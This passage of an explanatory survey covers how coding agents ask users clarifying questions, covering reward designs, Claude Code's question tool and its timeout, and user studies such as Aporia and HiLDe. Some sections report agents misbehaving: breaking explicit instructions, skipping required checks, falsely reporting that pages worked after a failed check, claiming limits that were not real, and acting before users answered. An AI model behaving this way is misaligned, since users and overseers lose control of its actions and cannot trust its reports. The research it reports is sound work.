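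Unlike the HiL-Bench reward, this one gives no bonus for each good question. The agent gains from asking only if the answer improves its work, and asking the user to inspect code is worthwhile only if it raises the task score by more than half of the maximum. In a task that involved finding the right functions to edit, training raised the share of vague requests the model asked about from half to all, and the trained model rarely asked about precise ones. When Sun and colleagues removed the effort penalties, the model increasingly asked questions that the user couldn't answer or had to research.

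Thirty-three people with programming experience also tried the model. They said it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, and they rated it higher overall than the untrained version (3.75 to 3.45), but it solved almost the same share of problems (71% to 70%). Some participants complained that the questions were generic, or that the agent went round in circles when they didn't have the details it asked for. The simulated user evidently didn't fully reflect how tiresome people find some questions.

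In all of these schemes, it can be hard to tell which of several questions helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question separately, based on how much the user's reply raises a second model's estimate of the probability of the correct final answer. If the estimate rises from 10% to 40%, for example, the reward is the logarithm of 4. The second model stays fixed throughout training, which stops the reward from drifting as the trained model changes. However, the method was designed for tasks with a recorded correct answer, and a design choice that depends on what the user wants may not have one.

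### What the methods miss

Even with CONTRA, agents asked only 38% of the needed questions on average. During discovery, the models proposed most of the needed questions within about four rounds, but only 50% remained after the checks. Models that seem not to notice a gap may therefore be able to find it when told to list every possible question. Picking the right questions from a long list is harder, because fewer than a quarter of those that passed the checks were needed.

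None of CONTRA's checks measures whether anyone cares about the answer. A question about the exact wording of an error message passes its test because the two versions of the program print different text. Unlike the reward in *Asking What Matters*, CONTRA also doesn't check whether the user could know the answer.

CONTRA can also discard questions that matter, which is a more serious problem for architecture. Like any comparison of outputs, its test can't detect a choice that affects only structure or maintenance, such as whether to put all database access in a single module or spread it across twenty files. CONTRA would discard that question, probably at the relevance check, which only accepts questions about required behaviour. The test can also miss a choice that affects behaviour if the inputs don't reveal the difference. For example, both designs for Leth's category list would pass a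 comparison on one device. *CONTRA* acknowledges that a failed check doesn't prove that two answers are equivalent, but the method drops the question anyway.

CONTRA's plugin for Claude Code covers more kinds of choice, but only after the agent has written the code. One process extracts the decisions that the agent mentions in its final message, and another model reviews the changes independently. In a test on 40 small tasks from real Python projects, the two methods together found 262 decisions. The agent's final message left out 44% of these, and the independent review missed 34%. Nobody measured how many of the decisions mattered to a developer.

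In the plugin's demonstration, a user asks for support for decoding Brotli, a compression format, in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. After the agent reports that it has finished, the plugin lists five decisions: the agent added a new public name to the library, edited the documentation, left the minimum version of a dependency too old for Brotli, wrote no regression test, and told servers that the library accepts every format the dependency supports instead of adding only Brotli. The plugin backs up only the last decision with a test that distinguishes two behaviours. The new public name could be the hardest to reverse, and comparing outputs would not have revealed it.

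## How options are put to the human

When an agent decides to ask a question, the harness has to stop the work, show the user the choice and return the answer to the model. The agent can also type its question into the chat and end its turn, but Anthropic found that users took unnecessarily long to answer these questions. It tried three designs for Claude Code before settling on a tool named AskUserQuestion.

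### How Claude Code asks

Anthropic's first design added a field for questions to the tool that the agent calls when it has finished a plan. This was the easiest version to build, but it confused the model, which had to present a plan and ask about it at the same time. In Leth's app, the plan would already have put the category list in settings while the agent was still asking where the list should go. If the user's answer contradicted the plan, the agent might have had to submit the plan again.

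In the second design, the model wrote its questions in a fixed text format, such as a bulleted list with the alternatives in brackets, and the harness turned the text into a menu. The model usually got the format right, but sometimes it added extra sentences, left out options or abandoned the structure.

The third design gave the model a separate tool for asking questions. A tool call has named fields, so the harness receives the question and each option separately and doesn't have to find them in a paragraph. The model can call the tool at any point, and the harness then blocks the loop until the user answers. Anthropic reports that the model called this tool readily.

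According to Anthropic's current documentation, each call holds one to four questions with two to four options each, and a question can allow more than one selection. An application can also have the model attach a small mockup to each option when a picture would help, as with page layouts or colour schemes. These limits are design choices, and Spring AI Community's *AskUserQuestionTool*, a version of the same tool for another framework, accepts up to ten questions at a time.

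The listed options won't always include what the user wants, so the documentation tells developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts typed text. The model receives that text as the answer. An application can also let the user dismiss the whole card and type a general reply instead of answering the questions. This is useful when the questions rest on a mistake.

Subagents, which a main agent starts to do part of a job, can't use the AskUserQuestion tool. A subagent that reaches a decision point has to guess or report the problem to the main agent, which can then ask the user. If the main agent hands the whole storage layer to a subagent, the subagent may therefore silently make a choice that the main agent would have asked the user about. Developers who build their own agents can also remove the tool by accident if they restrict an agent to a list of tools and leave AskUserQuestion off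 it.

The pause can last indefinitely, but the program has to keep running while it waits, which is impractical if the person who can answer is away for days. The application can instead defer the question, so that the program saves the session, exits and resumes later. It can also send a notification by Slack, email or phone when the agent is waiting for approval.

### When nobody answers

For a time in 2026, Claude Code by default answered its own questions if the user did not reply in time. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a developer describes watching the agent ask a question, answer it after 60 seconds, and continue working. The developer at first suspected a bug, but it was a new feature for people who had stepped away from the keyboard. Anthropic later made waiting the default again and kept the timer as an option.

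Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who made the tool, took responsibility for the 60-second limit on the forum Hacker News. Users had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He apologised for the rollout and said the limit should have been opt-in from the start and listed in the changelog. One commenter sympathised, having left an agent on a job meant to take hours and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. In *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, Tsukuboshi recommends that users who turn the timer on choose a timeout to suit the task and not rely on it too heavily, since the questions are there to get their judgment.

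Shihipar also wrote that he had not intended the tool as a safety gate, though it had become one for some users. This explains much of the disagreement. If a question is a convenience, the agent can reasonably continue when a timer runs out, but a user who is counting on the agent to build nothing until they have chosen needs it to wait.

Later changes suggest that Anthropic now treats the user's answer more as a requirement for continuing. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic blocked applications that run Claude Code in the background from setting an undocumented timeout on questions. In its Cowork cloud sessions, it also stopped hooks, scripts that run automatically before or after a tool call, from replacing the user's answer before the model reads it.

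A commenter in the Hacker News discussion describes similar trouble with OpenAI's Codex. The commenter says that it has a 60-second timeout that OpenAI won't let users disable, and that some users have modified its open-source code to add the option. If this one account is right, a Codex user who thinks for two minutes may find that the agent has already chosen.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows its questions in a panel that also accepts typed answers. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that a timeout broke the chat. Someone replied with a suggested way to reproduce the bug, which was to leave the panel open for a while and then type a custom answer. The bug therefore affected people who took time to think and then rejected all the listed options, the users a pause is supposed to help most. The reply also said that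 a build from June 15 should include a fix, but the user still had problems in version 3.7.40.

Users can also select an option by accident. Several people in the Hacker News discussion complained that Claude Code had started to respond to mouse clicks, so clicking on the terminal window to bring it to the front could select an option. If the agent restates the choice before it builds, the user has a chance to catch the mistake.

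### Pauses written as instructions

Users can also create pauses by writing rules into the prompt. In *How I'm using coding agents in September, 2025*, the programmer Jesse Vincent gives the prompt he uses to start new work. The agent must look at the project, then ask questions one at a time, preferably multiple choice, until it understands the idea. It then describes the design in sections of 200 to 300 words and asks after each one whether it looks right so far. Vincent considers the short sections particularly important because he tends to tune out and think "it's probably fine" when an agent gives him a long block of text.

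Vincent allows one question per message, while Claude Code's tool allows up to four per call. Putting four questions on one card means fewer interruptions, but the agent has to write the later ones before it knows the earlier answers. This is safe when the questions don't depend on each other. But if one card asks where to store the categories and how deletions should reach other devices, the second question becomes pointless if the user chooses to store the categories in settings.

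Vincent keeps his general rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. *Workflow*, which is based on his post, includes a copy. The agent should normally just do what he asks, along with any obvious follow-up work, and pause for confirmation only when:

- there is more than one reasonable way to do the job, and it matters which one the agent picks
- the work would remove code that is already there or reorganise much of it
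- it genuinely doesn't understand the request
- he asks how to approach something, in which case it should answer and not start building

The first condition is close to the definition of a decision point, though it doesn't require the agent to check whether the code or the instructions already settle the matter. The second applies even when there is only one sensible option, so it works more like a permission prompt.

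The same file also tells the agent to always stop and ask for clarification instead of making assumptions. Taken literally, that would override the list, because nearly every function involves an assumption. Some of the narrower rules are probably easier for an agent to follow, since it doesn't have to judge how much a choice matters. It must discuss framework changes and major refactoring first and get Vincent's explicit approval for backward compatibility, but it should fix bugs without asking.

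An instruction can't force an agent to wait the way a blocked loop can. Vincent's agent sometimes starts writing code before he can stop it, and he then presses Esc and rewinds the conversation. Changes to his standing instructions made this much less common. With a question tool, the harness makes the agent wait, but only after the model chooses to call it. The two work well together because the instruction can specify when to call the tool.

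### A question for the category list

A good question about where Leth's app should keep its categories might look like this:

> **Should people see the same categories on all their devices?**
>
> 1. Yes. Store the list in the synced data model (recommended). A category added on a phone also appears on a tablet. This needs soft deletes, a step that creates the starter categories, and a default category that survives renaming.
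> 2. No. Store the list in the app's settings. This takes the least code, but each device keeps its own list.
> 3. Not in the first version. Store the list in settings now and move it later. The move will require all the work in option 1, plus transferring the lists people have already made.
>
> I recommend option 1 because the app's main data already syncs and the move gets harder as more people use the app. If each person will only use one device, option 2 is better.

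The question is about what people will see, so the user can answer it without knowing how the app stores data. Each option includes a consequence for the people using the app and a drawback for whoever builds it. The last sentence gives the fact that would change the recommendation, which the user is more likely to know than the agent.

Suppose the agent instead asks, "Where should I store categories?" and offers either settings, marked as recommended and described as simple and lightweight, or the data model, described as more flexible but more complex. Nothing in this version is false, but most people would choose settings.

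The agent in Leth's account would probably have written the second version, since it had proposed settings itself. An agent can recognise that a list could go in two places without knowing why the difference matters. In one respect, the result is worse than a silent assumption, because the choice of settings is now recorded as the human's.

### The power of whoever writes the options

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion recommended that Shihipar read *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein's book on how the arrangement of choices influences people. Much of the research in that field concerns defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, and when they had to opt out, 82%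 did. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed.

The percentages won't carry over to software, but the comparison between the groups helps distinguish a recommendation from a default. In Claude Code without a timer, the agent waits if the user does nothing, so the user is in roughly the position of the third group. With a timer, the agent acts on its own preference if the user does nothing, so its recommendation is in practice a default.

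Even without a timer, a recommendation can strongly influence the user's choice. Some question tools instruct the model to put its preferred option first and label it as recommended, so the user reads the other options as departures from it. The user may also defer to the agent because it has usually read more of the code. A user who approves permission prompts by habit may well accept labelled recommendations the same way.

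Removing the recommendation would avoid this influence, but the agent can often identify which design fits the existing code, and a user who doesn't know this would have to guess or read the code. It is better to have users state their priorities before they see the options, as Leth does. If someone has already said that people will use the app on a phone and a tablet, a recommendation of settings will look wrong to them. The agent can also give the reason for its recommendation, so the user can check it.

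A missing option is harder to notice than a bad recommendation. All six builds of UT Austin's rate limiter admitted requests with a cost of zero. An agent that also admits them by default might ask the user only whether to log them, and never mention that it could reject them. The user would then decide about logging, but not about whether to admit the requests, which is the choice the course's designers cared about.

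Options can also share an assumption that may be wrong. If an agent asks "Should I store the categories in settings or in a local file?", both options assume the list is needed on only one device, because neither would put it on a second. Other menus present two things as alternatives when the user could have both. The multiple-selection setting solves that problem if the agent identifies the options as compatible.

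The format can encourage weak options. Claude Code's tool requires at least two per question, and *brainstorming*, a reusable skill based on Vincent's method, has the agent always propose two or three approaches before settling on one. This helps the agent look beyond its first idea, but when there is only one sensible design, the agent has to invent an alternative, which makes it look as if the sensible design was chosen over a real one. The agent probably shouldn't ask if it can't describe a situation in which someone would prefer the second option.

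The free-text field lets the user give an answer that isn't on the menu, but only if they know what is missing. Leth knew because he had shipped apps that sync. Someone building their first app would be more likely to pick from the list. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion called the option selector the most annoying thing in Claude Code and wanted to answer in plain text, while another regularly tells the agent to use the selector because it is easier. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* describes an agent that asks yes-or-no questions instead of offering menus, which leaves even less room for an answer the agent didn't expect.

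### Ask, Don't Equip

An agent's menus can also reveal what the agent is inclined to do next. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the records of a project in which a person directed coding agents that were trying to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. These kernels calculate attention, the step in which a language model relates the words in a text to each other. The researchers compared the kernels with FlashAttention-3 (FA3) and its successor, both written by expert teams.

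The archive covers 16 sessions, with 162 messages from the human and about 11,500 tool calls by the agents. In the nine sessions that ran in Claude Code, the agent asked the human 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop. In its messages in those sessions, the agent also said 126 times that something was limited or impossible.

In many cases, the agent's view of what was possible turned out to be wrong. Oliaro and colleagues describe six turning points, each of which began with a question from the human. These are four of them, with the wording of the questions shortened:

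| The human's question | What the agent believed | What it found when it checked | Speed relative to FA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which configurations are bringing the average down? | It was already working on the right priority | Three groups of configurations were still using slow fallback code | 0.44 to 0.96 on average |
| Why can FA3 be fast under the same rules when we can't? | It had reached a genuine ceiling | Every call wasted 2 to 5 microseconds on a step outside the kernel | 1.02 to 1.13 on average |
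| Is this really a limit on registers? | The hardware capped one configuration | Its conclusion about the limit was wrong | 0.84 to about 0.95 for that configuration |
| Do our tests cover how people actually use this? | Passing all 40 tests meant the work was done | Only 52 of 58 cases in a fuller set were correct | 1.10 on average on the fuller set, after fixes |

None of these questions told the agent how to make the code faster. According to Oliaro and colleagues, every large gain followed a question that either rejected a claimed limit or moved the agent to another part of the system. The agent could have made each measurement earlier with the tools it had, but it had no reason to.

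Before the second question in the table, the agent believed it had reached a ceiling. If it had written a menu then, it might have offered to accept the result, try a few more changes to the kernel, or move on to another configuration. The actual improvement came from outside the kernel, so even someone choosing carefully among those options would have missed it, and a recommendation to stop would have looked reasonable.

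Before this project, Oliaro and colleagues had built an agent that ran without human guidance and chose from a human-written menu of sixteen kinds of optimisation. It also had retrieved documentation, a store of past lessons and a profiler that summarised its results. On 26 configurations, it reached about half the speed of FA3. All its progress came in the first 35 of 133 steps, and every later version was a small edit to the same design. The agent that answered human questions reached 1.13 times the speed of FA3 on the same configurations. Good tools and a list of sensible options were evidently not enough when the improvement lay outside the list.

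The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the questions. Each approach had a single run, and the more successful agent had already spent two days on a related set of tests. The human also had systems expertise, and only 44 of their 162 messages were primarily questions, while 58 were directives. One of the researchers classified the messages after the kernels were finished, so the categories may fit this project better than others.

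The figure of 24 out of 35 doesn't show how often stopping was the recommended option or how often the human chose it. An option to stop is often sensible, since continuing costs money and the user may be satisfied. The project's harness may also have increased the number. A hook sent the agent back to work each of the 59 times it tried to finish before meeting the goal, so asking the human for permission may have been the most obvious way to stop.

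The kernel project also differs from the design choices that suit menus best, because most of the disputed points were facts the agent could measure. Under the protocol, it should have investigated them without asking. Whether people should see their categories on every device depends partly on what the product is for, which a profiler can't measure, so a short list of options with their consequences is a good format for that choice. A menu is much less suitable when the agent says that nothing more is possible, because the options then depend on the claim that most needs checking.

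Oliaro and colleagues have turned the recurring questions into a bank of 101 core questions that an agent can ask itself, such as whether a gap lies in the kernel or outside it. They adapted many of them from published accounts of other optimisation work, and 72 of the bank's entries have not yet been used to guide an agent. They have not tested whether the bank can replace the human.

Like the human's questions in the kernel project, Leth's question about two devices made the agent work out what would happen before it could answer, without proposing a design. A user who suspects that a menu is missing something can ask the same kind of question in the free-text field. If the menu offers settings or a local file, they can type "What happens on a second device?" instead of picking one.

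## What user studies show about deciding explicitly

Most of the evidence about whether questions help comes from benchmarks in which a language model plays the user. Two small experiments with real programmers each compared an ordinary assistant with a tool that shows programmers the choices in their code. Three researchers worked on both tools, so the two results are not fully independent.

### Decision-oriented programming

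*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (April 2026) proposes that the programmer and the agent work from a shared list of decisions instead of a chat and a long written plan. Aporia is a VS Code prototype of this idea.

The paper's example is Nikos, who is building a website for managing a scientific conference and wants to restrict who can see the details of a submitted paper:

1. Nikos types this goal, and Aporia responds with yes-or-no questions, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?"
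2. He opens the question and sees an argument for each answer, with links to the relevant code.
3. He answers yes. The question also reminds him that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names, so he adds that as a comment.
4. The answer goes into the Decision Bank, Aporia's editable list of decisions. He also enters a decision that Aporia didn't ask about, which is that administrators can see everything.
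5. For each decision, Aporia writes a test suite, a set of automated tests that check whether the program behaves as he decided.
6. When Nikos is satisfied with the list, he tells Aporia to build the feature. It edits the code and runs the tests.

Aporia uses three copies of Claude Code, one to write the questions, one to write the tests and one to edit the program. It shows five questions at a time because longer lists overwhelmed people in early trials and shorter ones left them waiting.

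### Questions, options and criteria

Aporia's questions follow a notation called Questions, Options, Criteria (QOC). A question identifies an issue in the design, the options are its possible answers, and the criteria are the grounds for choosing between them. For Leth's app, the question would be where to keep the categories:

| Option | Same list on every device | Little code to write |
|---|---|---|
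| App settings | No | Yes |
| Synced data model | Yes | No |

In Aporia, the options are always yes and no, and the arguments and code references serve as the criteria.

An architecture decision record contains much of the same information as a QOC table, which sets out the alternatives for someone who has yet to choose. The record also covers the circumstances and consequences of the choice, because it has to explain the choice to people who arrive later. A team could use a QOC table to make the decision and then copy the table into the record.

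The Decision Bank holds less than a full decision record. It keeps a yes or no and an optional comment, so it records the programmer's reason only if they type it. Each decision also has to be small enough to understand at a glance and concrete enough to test, such as "Reviewers can't see authors' names." A team using Aporia would still need decision records for choices about the structure of the code, such as "Put all database access in one module," because a test of the program's behaviour can't check them.

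### The Aporia experiment

Fourteen programmers took part: six professional software engineers and eight students. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, and both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One task was to control who could see what on a paper's page, as in the Nikos example. The other was to give administrators a ranked list of eligible reviewers. The order of the tools and tasks varied across participants.

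Participants made 13.5 times as many elicited decisions (those made in response to the agent's questions) with Aporia as with Claude Code. This mostly reflects that Aporia asks far more questions. The total number of decisions is more informative because it includes those participants made without being asked. It was 2.99 times as high with Aporia, so the questions didn't merely replace decisions that people would have made anyway.

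These counts don't measure how carefully people decided, because every answer in Aporia counted as a decision. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. The same person decided to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the website stored no such information. The code references helped others. One participant would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it after Aporia showed that the existing code already had one. Nine of the 14 participants said the questions raised points they hadn't considered, while four found some questions irrelevant.

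The researchers also tested whether participants knew what their programs did. After each task, participants described the rules their program enforced, without access to the code. For the paper page, the researchers turned each description into a grid, with a row for each kind of information and a column for each kind of user. They filled in a second grid from the submitted code and compared the two. A cell counted as a match if the grids agreed, a mismatch if they conflicted, and "not described" if the participant hadn't mentioned the rule.

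One participant wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing", but the code didn't check who was requesting the PDF, so unrelated users could open it. This was a mismatch in one of the grid's 20 cells. The participant's description matched the code in 17 of the others and didn't cover the remaining two.

When participants used Aporia, an average of 4.7% of the rules they described were mismatches, compared with 12.1% when they used Claude Code. Participants described about eleven rules with either tool, so the difference is less than one wrong belief per person. The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for task and order, estimates that mismatches were 79% less likely with Aporia.

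The result is statistically significant, but the analysis treats the cells as independent, and one missing check can make several of them wrong. Filling in the grids also takes judgment. The participant in the example wrote that authors could see everything "except pending reviews", and the researchers recorded this as a plain "no" for reviews, although their scheme had a value for conditional access.

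A mismatch can mean that the participant forgot or misunderstood a decision, or that the agent failed to carry it out. The score doesn't separate these causes. It also can't show which part of Aporia helped, because participants received the questions, the Decision Bank and the tests together.

Participants rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the test suites 3.3. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests that either tool produced. Several used the test names to decide what to try on the website. With Claude Code, seven participants began to doubt their designs only when they had to describe the rules in the survey. One said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

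Measured workload, including mental demand and frustration, did not differ significantly between the tools, though with 14 participants a modest difference could easily go undetected. Three participants had trouble redirecting Aporia when they changed their minds about the goal partway through.

### HiLDe and the choices inside a line of code

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested a code completion assistant that shows programmers choices as small as the name of one function.

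A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible token at each step. Programmers normally see only the finished code, but HiLDe highlights a few places where a different token would have changed the program in an important way. In a function that stores passwords, for example, it highlights the name of the hashing algorithm. The programmer can open a list of the model's alternatives, read how they differ and pick one. HiLDe then rewrites the code that follows.

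The model's uncertainty is a poor guide to what to highlight because it doesn't measure whether a choice matters. A model may have high uncertainty about an unimportant variable name and low uncertainty about a popular but insecure function. HiLDe therefore uses a second model to rate how much each alternative would affect the program, and combines this rating with the first model's uncertainty.

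Eighteen programmers each completed two short tasks with HiLDe and two with a baseline assistant. The baseline used the same model and could show up to five complete alternatives, but it didn't highlight or explain the differences between them. The researchers picked tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code and didn't tell participants to focus on security.

Participants left an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities in their code with HiLDe, 31% fewer than the 3.89 they left with the baseline. They deliberately repaired a vulnerability 42 times, 71% of them with HiLDe. They also took about twice as long to accept each suggestion when using HiLDe.

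In the password-hashing task, everyone who used the baseline ended up with insecure hashing because it suggested only SHA-256 without a salt (random data that makes identical passwords produce different hashes). HiLDe listed stronger alternatives, so people could choose one even if they hadn't known about it before.

HiLDe was less useful in a task about restricting file access to one folder. Participants using it often chose an alternative that blocked one way of reaching files outside the folder, but none of them blocked a second way, through symbolic links (files that point to another location). The only person who did was using the baseline and had consulted outside documentation. Choosing the better option on a list may have made HiLDe users think the problem was solved.

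Participants were about equally confident in their solutions with both tools, at 4.4 out of 5 with HiLDe and 4.5 with the baseline. The paper's averages show slightly less trust in AI-generated code after using HiLDe, 3.39 compared with 3.72, although the paper says that participants trusted it more. Lower trust would fit better with the paper's description of people becoming more aware of the model's limitations.

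In security decisions, unlike many design choices, one option is often better whatever the user wants. HiLDe's results therefore show that people choose better when they can see and understand the alternatives. The results are weaker evidence that such a tool helps people work out their own preferences, although one participant said it "helped me realize my intent because I wasn't aware of it before".

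### Cognitive debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students whose software project stalled in the eighth week of a course. Simple changes kept breaking other parts of the program. The students blamed messy code, but none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

Storey uses the term cognitive debt for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its own system. It can build up while the code works and the tests pass. She distinguishes it from intent debt, the lack of a written account of goals, constraints and reasons. Decision records address intent debt directly, but they reduce cognitive debt only if people read and understand them. Storey advises teams to record the reason for a decision when they make it, because they may not be able to recover it later.

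Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources on cognitive debt, most of them articles by practitioners. Some describe developers who can't explain code they have merged and who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. Suggested remedies include decision records, smaller changes, and an agent that quizzes developers about the code and blocks a commit until they can explain it. The review doesn't estimate how common the problem is or test the remedies. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) states that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

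Experiments have addressed the narrower question of how well individuals understand code after working with an AI assistant. Most tested people on a library or an existing codebase, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested them on code they had just produced. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and in a third that the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written alone, 80% in the code from the chatbot session and 66.9% in the unseen code.

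Working with a chatbot left people with a partial understanding, but it cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15. Participants who relied heavily on the generated code and copied the task description into their prompts took longer to find errors afterwards. Some had checked the code only superficially, and one described this as "a problem for my future self".

Finding a planted error, such as an off-by-one number, requires familiarity with particular lines. Someone could have that and still not know why the team chose a certain data model. The participants also worked alone and took the test in the same session, whereas Storey is concerned with what teams lose over time. Coding agents may leave a larger gap in understanding than chatbots do. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding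 agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

Evidence from working developers is less clear. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which could be a sign of cognitive debt. But reviews changed similarly in projects without agents, so Awan doesn't attribute the change to agents.

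Of these studies, the Aporia experiment comes closest to testing whether deciding explicitly helps people keep understanding their code. Its participants described their programs more accurately, but they did so minutes after finishing, and they had worked alone on unfamiliar code. Nobody has tested whether a team that decides this way can still explain its system a year later.

### Whether agents carry out the choice

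Explicit decisions are of little use if the agent then builds something else. In November, Brinsa (2026) warned in *Fact Brief* that coding agents often fail to respond properly when users correct them. The main figures came from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions, the latest from April 2026.

Tang and colleagues used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected a coding agent or objected to its work. The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal change to let a database column accept empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. In another 27% of episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left something out.

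Brinsa highlights the finding that in 91% of visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, while in only 3% it corrected itself. The 91% figure is therefore not evidence that agents ignore corrections. Self-corrections were bound to be rare, because the study included only problems that a developer had complained about.

Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution. The other 91% may include many successful fixes, since users are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works. The study therefore can't show how often agents ignore a correction. The 38% is a share of the episodes that drew a complaint, so it doesn't measure how often agents break instructions. The number of such episodes per user message fell over time, although broken instructions made up a growing share of them.

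Controlled tests give better evidence that agents fail to follow instructions they have received. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned corrections from real coding sessions into 29 checks and tested six models on later tasks. On average, the models satisfied 32% of the checks without any record of the user's preferences and 55% when given all the rules. They satisfied 70% when the rules came with explicit criteria and a checker tested the work against them. The checks came from cases where an agent had already gone against the user, so agents probably follow ordinary instructions more often.

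The agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Another study, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), found that 28% of the functions for which an agent had acknowledged a rule still broke it. An agent that restates a choice correctly may therefore still build something else. That is a good reason to write a test for each decision, as Aporia does, even if people seldom read the tests.

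In *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web applications from visual designs, agents generally used the technologies that the task specified but skipped many of the required checks. In 73% of runs, they skipped the required comparison of each page with the design. In one run, the checking script stopped because a program was missing, but the agent still reported that the login and pages worked.

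If this pattern holds more widely, an agent is more likely to obey "use the synced data model" than "ask me before you change the data model". The second instruction is about how the agent works, as were the checks that agents skipped in *VISTA*. This is another reason for the harness to enforce pauses wherever it can.

Agents can also be too compliant. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Chattopadhyay (2026) repeatedly asked Codex and Claude Code to refactor small programs further (reorganise the code without changing what it does). All five models kept editing after the code was clean, and resumed when asked again even after declaring the work complete. An agent that behaves this way may also carry out a poor decision without objecting, so its compliance isn't a sign that the user chose well.

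An agent that obeys a written decision causes a different problem when the decision is out of date. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, created 40 Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature, 90% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

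Wu's remedy is to add a sentence to the user's instructions giving the existing code precedence. This raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4% to 91%, and all the tests passed. The rule works well for conventions such as how a program prints messages, but it could be harmful for decision records. Suppose the record for Leth's app requires categories to sync between the user's devices, and an agent later stores a new group of categories in settings. The record is still right and the code is wrong, so an agent that gave the code precedence would repeat the mistake. Unless the project's history shows which is current, the agent should stop and ask. Claude Code detected the conflict in nearly every run but didn't stop to ask.

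## How much people decide in practice

In benchmarks and experiments, researchers create the moments when an agent could ask a person to choose. Records of ordinary use show how often agents stop to ask, and how much people decide when nobody is testing them.

### Who stops the work, and why

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers at the company studied Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn begins when the agent starts work on a message, and ends when it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. The researchers had Claude read 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons why work stopped. These were the most common:

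| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
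| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the choices between approaches, and perhaps the vague requests, resemble decision points. When the agent asks for a password or a test result, the human supplies information without deciding anything. Some of the interruptions to supply context or corrections probably happened where the agent should have asked a question.

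Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more often as tasks got harder, but that rate rose more slowly. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the counts.

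*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. Anthropic had found that the agent stopped more often than people interrupted it. If about a third of the stops in SWE-chat offered a choice between approaches, as in Anthropic's sample, these users saw such a choice roughly once in a hundred turns.

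The two studies may disagree because they covered different people or counted stops differently. SWE-chat has only 589 users, and 16% of its sessions come from the company whose tool records the logs. Newer models probably don't explain the gap, since the rates in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

SWE-chat's users mostly exercised control after the agent had finished a turn. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. This figure is rough, because the labelling model's judgments of whether a prompt contained an objection matched those of human annotators in only 79% of test cases. The rate was similar whether the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code or none of it. People who leave all the coding to an agent evidently still make decisions, many of them by reacting to a result.

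In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

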